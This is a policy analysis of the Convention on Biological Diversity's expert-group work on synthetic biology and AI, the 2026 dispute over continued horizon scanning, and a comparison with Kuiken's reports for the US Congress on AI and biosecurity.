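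Without the study, the group relied mainly on 29 written submissions and an online forum with 185 contributions, half of them from organisations. Both sources are useful for collecting examples and opinions, but they depend on who chose to write in and cannot show how common or large an effect is.

The group's list of current benefits includes a synthetic substitute for the horseshoe crab blood that drug makers use in safety tests, which reduces the pressure on wild crabs. But the experts disagreed about what counted as a current benefit and had no agreed method for measuring one. They described the list as illustrative rather than the result of an assessment.

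The secretariat had prepared an overview of the latest technology in 12 areas. The experts picked five as priorities: AI and computational biology; bioremediation and waste reduction; artificial cells, synthetic genomics and artificial biochemical pathways; uses in conservation; and microbiome engineering, which alters the communities of microbes that live in soils, plants or animals. They had time to discuss only AI.

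The 2024 group had already assessed AI, but bioremediation, microbiome engineering and the engineering of threatened species for conservation were among the 12 items it had left unassessed. Two successive expert groups thus considered these subjects important but did not get to them. The 2026 group met in person for four days and had to deal with the action plan, the study and two lists of benefits before it turned to new technology.

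In its conclusions, the group recognised the importance of horizon scanning and said that the Parties "may" consider a process for assessing new developments. It did not ask for the 2023–2024 process to resume.

### The dispute over continuing

In June 2026 the secretariat proposed that another expert group assess all five priority areas. The proposal went to SBSTTA's meeting in Nairobi, which began on 27 July.

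The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research opposed more scanning. Its position paper for the meeting, *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026), warned against "another horizon scanning with no practical impact". The network argued that national authorities already have largely adequate methods for assessing synthetic biology case by case, but that many lack the laboratories, equipment and trained staff to use them. It wanted the Convention to spend its limited money on the action plan. To support this, it cited the capacity-building findings of the independent study, which the expert group had found insufficiently rigorous two months earlier.

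Campaign groups also wanted more capacity, but mainly for assessment and regulation. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) called this capacity a prerequisite for precautionary decisions. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (2026) asked for precaution and for free, prior and informed consent, because people know little about how engineered microbes and corals would interact with native species. It also supported continuing the expert group, and wanted it to consider social, economic and cultural effects and to include members from all seven regions into which indigenous peoples group themselves for UN purposes.

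The two sides disagree mainly about what a national regulator can do alone. Case-by-case assessment starts when a developer applies for permission. By then a country may have little time to train staff or find out what data it needs, and it may receive no application at all if the organism arrives from a neighbouring country. Scanning could give earlier warning, but the cycle completed in 2024 produced detailed assessments of only five topics, and a country without a working laboratory could do little with a warning.

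Governments divided along similar lines. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026), Zimbabwe wanted to put the available money into the action plan rather than a new expert group. Panama, supported by Argentina, said a new group would duplicate work under the Nagoya Protocol and at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). But the Nagoya Protocol deals with access and benefit sharing and does not assess new technologies. The OECD does work on biosafety, but most of its members are rich countries, so for the developing countries that had asked in Cali for help, it is a poor substitute for a new group.

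Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026) give a fuller list of positions in *CBD*, an article for the Third World Network. Lim sat on the 2019 group with Kuiken, and Sirinathsinghji sat on its successor. They report that Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania spoke in favour of a new expert group. Written statements from the European Union, Japan, Switzerland, Mexico, Colombia, Peru, Cuba, Morocco and several others also supported one. In their written statements, Australia and New Zealand joined Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe in proposing to end the process. Egypt, Russia and Costa Rica specifically wanted horizon scanning to continue.

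Supporters clearly outnumbered opponents, but the Parties normally decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a proposal. Some delegates would not discuss what a new group might do because they thought this would imply consent to creating it. Negotiators got around this by adding an opposing paragraph.

The draft in the Convention on Biological Diversity's recommendation of 1 August therefore contains both options in square brackets. In one, COP17 would establish an expert group to work on some combination of AI, conservation uses and methods for assessing impacts. In the other, COP17 would decide that a new group "is not necessary" at present. Sirinathsinghji and Lim report that the bracketed terms of reference also include a review of the horizon scanning method with a view to using it again.

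The delegates did agree on a stocktake. Under the draft, the secretariat would review all the Convention's work on synthetic biology since 2010 and look for gaps and duplication. The review could test the claim that others already do this work, but the results would not be due until shortly before COP19, probably in 2030.

COP17 considered the draft in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted a decision on synthetic biology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists synthetic biology among the negotiated decisions but does not give the terms, so it does not show whether the Parties created another expert group or whether horizon scanning will resume.

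## What the expert groups and Kuiken say about AI in biology

AI is the only technology that both the 2024 and the 2026 expert groups had time to discuss. Kuiken has also written about it, but for the US Congress rather than the Convention.

### How AI enters synthetic biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists have long been able to read a protein's sequence much faster than they can work out its shape. Kuiken (2023) cites an estimate in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, a Congressional Research Service report, that researchers had worked out about 100,000 structures, compared with billions of known protein sequences. In 2021, researchers showed that the AI program AlphaFold could predict a protein's shape even when nobody knew of a similar structure.

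Other models generate sequences that may never have existed in nature. A researcher chooses a property, such as stability at high temperature, and the model generates the sequence of a protein or a piece of DNA that might have it.

Designs still have to be built and tested, and machines now do more of that work. A biofoundry is a facility that combines robots, software and biology to build and test engineered organisms quickly. A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Kuiken describes early research in which language models turned written instructions into code for laboratory robots. The preliminary results were similar to the work of a graduate student guided by a professor, although longer instructions caused problems.

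The models learn from large collections of biological data. Kuiken cites an analysis that found more than 1,700 databases of genomes, proteins and related information. AlphaFold's developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, which is public and funded by the US government. Other collections are private, such as that of the company Ginkgo Bioworks, which says it holds more than two billion protein sequences. Gaps and errors in the data limit what a model can do, and the choice of data can bias its results.

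### What the 2019 and 2024 groups found

The 2019 group, which included Kuiken, mentioned AI only briefly. The Convention on Biological Diversity's report of the meeting lists it as an example of increasingly sophisticated methods, alongside new genome editing techniques and more complex engineering of metabolism. The report lists biofoundries under applications instead, and notes that some of their products were already on the market. The experts also warned that the speed of development and the spread of tools in synthetic biology as a whole could make risk assessment harder.

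By early 2024 ChatGPT had made generative AI familiar, and that year's group assessed the subject in detail. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's note for SBSTTA, the experts identified four main uses:

- language models that help with regulatory texts and risk assessments
- design tools that propose new proteins and genetic elements
- automation of laboratories, breeding and greenhouses
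- systems that join engineered organisms to digital technology, such as crops that give off a fluorescent signal to guide AI-run farming

The group expected start-ups to bring novel proteins to market within three to five years, and plant breeding to change more slowly. The experts saw scaling up from the laboratory as a limiting factor because turning an algorithm's output into a working application was still difficult and needed human expertise.

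They expected the effects on biodiversity to depend on the application. An engineered protein might break down plastic waste but might also persist in the environment or disturb soil microbes. A synthetic substitute for a natural product could relieve pressure on a wild species, or could disrupt a trade that had given people a reason to protect that species.

The group also found places where existing rules are poorly suited to AI. An AI-generated sequence may have no donor organism for risk assessors to examine and nothing familiar to compare the result with. The supplementary protocol on liability covers living modified organisms but not products such as synthetic proteins, so a harmful protein could fall outside it.

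Benefit-sharing is also difficult. Lai and colleagues doubted in 2019 that anyone could reliably trace one sequence to one country. The 2024 experts pointed out that a model may draw on thousands or millions of sequences to produce a single design. The Cali Fund avoids the tracing problem, but companies can choose whether to pay into it.

### The 2026 lists

In early 2026 the Convention's online forum returned to the subject. According to the European Biosafety Association's *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026), contributors considered the merging of AI and automation with synthetic biology the most striking change since 2023. They singled out biofoundries run largely by AI, where people play a much smaller part in designing, making and testing organisms.

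The expert group that met in May had little time left for AI and produced a single page of "preliminary considerations". The Convention on Biological Diversity's report of the meeting lists four potential benefits:

- faster development of conservation tools
- wider participation in research through open-access tools
- better predictive models for risk assessment
- fitter living modified organisms, including highly competitive strains, for use in contained or controlled environments

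The list of potential harms has ten brief entries, with little explanation of how each would occur, though the earlier assessment makes the mechanism fairly clear in several cases.

One entry concerns opaque algorithms. A risk assessor wants to know what a developer changed, why, and what else the change might do, but an AI model can supply a design without reasons that a person could check. Regulators can still test the finished organism, so opacity matters most where testing is difficult, as with a new microbe's behavior in soil over twenty years. Opacity also matters if the risk assessment itself relies on an AI prediction, so the better predictive models on the list of benefits are a less straightforward gain than they look.

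The group's concerns also included reduced human oversight as AI and automation converge. In a conventional laboratory, people look at the results of each stage before deciding on the next. If software picks a design, robots build and test it, and software then uses the results to pick another, a person may see only the start and the end. The group's predecessor had said in 2024, two years earlier, that the technology still needed human expertise.

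Fitness appears on both lists. A microbe that grows unusually well makes a fermentation tank more productive. If it escapes or someone releases it on purpose, the same advantage could help it displace wild microbes. The group gave super-competitive plant varieties as another example. The risk depends on what the designer has optimised, since a strain adapted to a warm tank full of nutrients may do badly in a cold river.

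Two entries deal with concentration. Few organisations have all the data, computing power and specialists needed to build a large model. The countries whose plants and microbes supplied the sequences may have no control over the resulting model and receive little of the income. A related entry extends the older argument about synthetic vanilla. If AI makes natural products easier to copy, the copies could displace the livelihoods and traditional knowledge of the people who produce the originals.

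The remaining entries are:

- more opportunities to misuse AI
- "dual-use" concerns, meaning that the same research can serve harmful ends
- the environmental and social costs of computing infrastructure
- development that moves faster than regulators can oversee or detect it

The experts did not estimate the likelihood or size of any effect on these lists, and they cited no evidence for individual entries. The ten harms therefore don't necessarily outweigh the four benefits, particularly as several of the harms overlap. The problem extends beyond AI. A bracketed paragraph in the Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision for COP17 notes that there is no clear method for identifying new developments in synthetic biology and assessing their impacts on biodiversity.

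### Kuiken's analysis for Congress

Kuiken alone wrote the 2023 report, whose full title is "Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences: Uses, Safety, Security, and Oversight". The Congressional Research Service lists only one version, dated 22 November 2023. He used the same title for a talk at North Carolina State University on 15 April 2025. The talk's abstract, published with the podcast episode *AI in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2025), closely follows the report's summary and adds recent activity by Congress and the executive branch.

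The Congressional Research Service published a shorter briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, on 16 July 2026 and updated it on 16 November. Targeted News Service names Kuiken as the author. Like his 2023 briefing on the Convention, these documents set out options for Congress and do not recommend one.

In the 2023 report, Kuiken treats AI as a general tool for biology. Researchers use it to find the genetic basis of a trait, predict the structure of proteins, look for new drugs and plan experiments. He pays particular attention to "de-skilling", where software and robots take over work that once required hands-on experience. This could let more people take part in research, but it could also enable more people to cause accidents or deliberate harm.

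Kuiken repeatedly distinguishes between a design and a working organism. To turn a design into an organism, someone has to synthesise the DNA, which means making the physical molecule from a sequence on a computer. The DNA then has to function in a living cell as the designer intended. To test a new protein, researchers usually have the bacterium *E. coli* produce it and then check whether it matches the prediction. Kuiken notes that most such predictions had failed in the past, although newer models might reduce the number of failures.

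About two months after Kuiken's report came out, the 2024 expert group made the same point about the move "from digital to physical". Kuiken saw it as a reason to be careful about claims of danger. He wrote that the severity of the risks from automation and de-skilling, and whether they exist in practice, was "an open debate". This is consistent with his 2013 comments to the Convention's secretariat, in which he asked for more detail about the experiments behind a passage on biosecurity.

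Governments can also intervene at the physical steps. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare the requested sequences with a database of regulated pathogens. Governments could control who buys desktop synthesis machines. A university could review risky AI projects as a condition of federal funding, much as institutions already do for some biological research.

Other options apply to the software. Under what Kuiken calls structured access, the developer of a model keeps control over how others use, modify or reproduce it. A government could also restrict the data that developers use for training. Kuiken points out that a model trained without certain dangerous sequences may be less able to design a toxin but also less able to find a drug. Such restrictions would also be hard to enforce, because much of the data is already in public databases and journals.

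Kuiken leaves Congress to decide whether to regulate AI across all its uses in biology or only in particular applications, tools or products. Congress would also have to decide whether oversight should begin with basic research, at the prototype stage or just before release, and whether to create a new agency or extend the powers of existing ones. Three federal agencies already share responsibility for biotechnology products, which is one possible model.

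Since then, the US government has acted mainly on the physical steps. The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 update describes two new policies. The first, from July, aims to stop high-risk life sciences research. It covers plans to create or modify a dangerous biological agent from a computer design, but generally excludes purely computational work unless an entity such as a country of concern is involved. The second, issued on 5 November, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis equipment only from certified suppliers, who must check customers and orders. These duties apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to developers of AI models.

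The update also describes autonomous laboratories that can run experiments with little or no active human participation. In 2023, Kuiken had described language models directing laboratory robots mostly as a possibility. AI-generated designs still need physical testing, but a person no longer has to carry out every step.

### Biodiversity in Montreal, biosecurity in Washington

The Convention's expert groups and Kuiken largely agree about what AI can do in biology, but they examine different consequences. The expert groups start from the Convention's objectives, so they ask what an application would do to species and ecosystems, who would profit, and what would happen to people who make their living from natural products. Kuiken's report for Congress focuses on laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and American competitiveness. It never mentions the Convention and contains almost nothing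 about how an AI-designed organism might behave in the wild, which was the subject of much of Kuiken's earlier work.

Some of the difference comes from the audience. In 2023, Kuiken singled out two AI and biology proposals on biological threats and public health preparedness, one of which had been introduced in both chambers of Congress. The two approaches also overlap. The 2024 and 2026 groups both listed dual use, and Kuiken warned that biased training data could disadvantage some populations and that access to data and models could be unequal.

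US policy discussions and the Convention negotiations differ most over sequence data. Kuiken reports US intelligence concerns about China's collection of American genomic data, and a national commission's proposal for a large American biobank that would reduce reliance on foreign databases. In 2026, members of Congress introduced bills to make biological data easier to use in AI models and to create a central resource for access to it. At the Convention, many countries see the same kind of data as taken from their own biodiversity and think users should pay for it.

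Policies based on one approach may therefore miss the concerns behind the other. Suppliers who screen DNA orders look for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. They would probably not stop a legitimate company from ordering DNA for an unusually competitive grass. An environmental regulator might notice the risk, but only if the company applied to release the grass. Kuiken ends his 2023 report by raising the possibility of international harmonisation. He names the United Nations as one of several possible routes but doesn't say which UN body.

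### The case for more oversight by the Convention

Critics of synthetic biology want the Convention to take the lead, and *Black Box Biotech* (Thomas, 2024) makes a detailed case for this. Jim Thomas, who formerly worked for the ETC Group, wrote the briefing for the African Centre for Biodiversity, which campaigns against corporate industrial expansion in African farming. The ETC Group reviewed the briefing and publishes it on its website.

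Thomas mainly argues that generative AI moves genetic engineering into a "black box". If nobody can trace or explain individual design decisions, he argues, regulators will struggle to assess safety and monitor what happens afterwards, and countries will find it harder to claim a share of the benefits or establish who is liable for damage. He adds that faster design could release a "deluge" of new organisms and proteins that would take many more people to assess.

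He also doubts that the technology will work as its promoters promise, and he compares their claims with those made for earlier genetically modified crops. This doubt is in some tension with his warning about a deluge, which he makes conditional on the tools being effective. His argument about data doesn't depend on their effectiveness, because technology companies are already gathering the world's genetic sequences to train models. He wants benefit-sharing rules to cover these companies whether or not their products succeed.

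Thomas asked Parties to commission a deeper assessment of AI at COP16, as the 2024 expert group had also proposed. According to his briefing, the experts advised that AI in synthetic biology could have "significant adverse impacts" on the Convention's objectives and needed further evaluation. They also suggested that Parties consider how to govern data sets, AI models and design tools. When SBSTTA discussed this in May 2024, a few countries, which Thomas describes as aligned with the biotechnology industry, wanted to end the whole scanning process. The request for an AI assessment remained in the draft only in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and in Cali the Parties gave the next group the broader mandate that left it so little time for AI.

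Thomas believes the Convention is "uniquely placed" to assess the field because it has followed biotechnology for three decades. It has long experience with modified organisms but limited influence over the companies that build the models. The 2024 group named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce among the firms investing in this area. All are based in the United States, which is not a Party. Other countries could still regulate the organisms and products that reach their territory.

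Opponents of further work reply that existing risk assessment is enough. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research broadly took this position at SBSTTA in July 2026. Its paper was about synthetic biology as a whole, but the argument extends easily to AI, because a regulator assesses a particular organism in a particular environment and can do so whether a person or a model designed it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2026 expert group also supported case-by-case assessment, but wanted it to follow the precautionary approach and include consultation with indigenous peoples and local communities.

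This reply is convincing for an engineered plant or microbe that a developer openly proposes to release, but weaker for synthetic proteins and other non-living products, which the Cartagena Protocol does not cover. Assessing organisms one at a time may also miss the combined effect of many releases, and it cannot determine who should profit from sequence data. If AI greatly increases the number of applications, even a sound method will fail in a country with only a few trained assessors.
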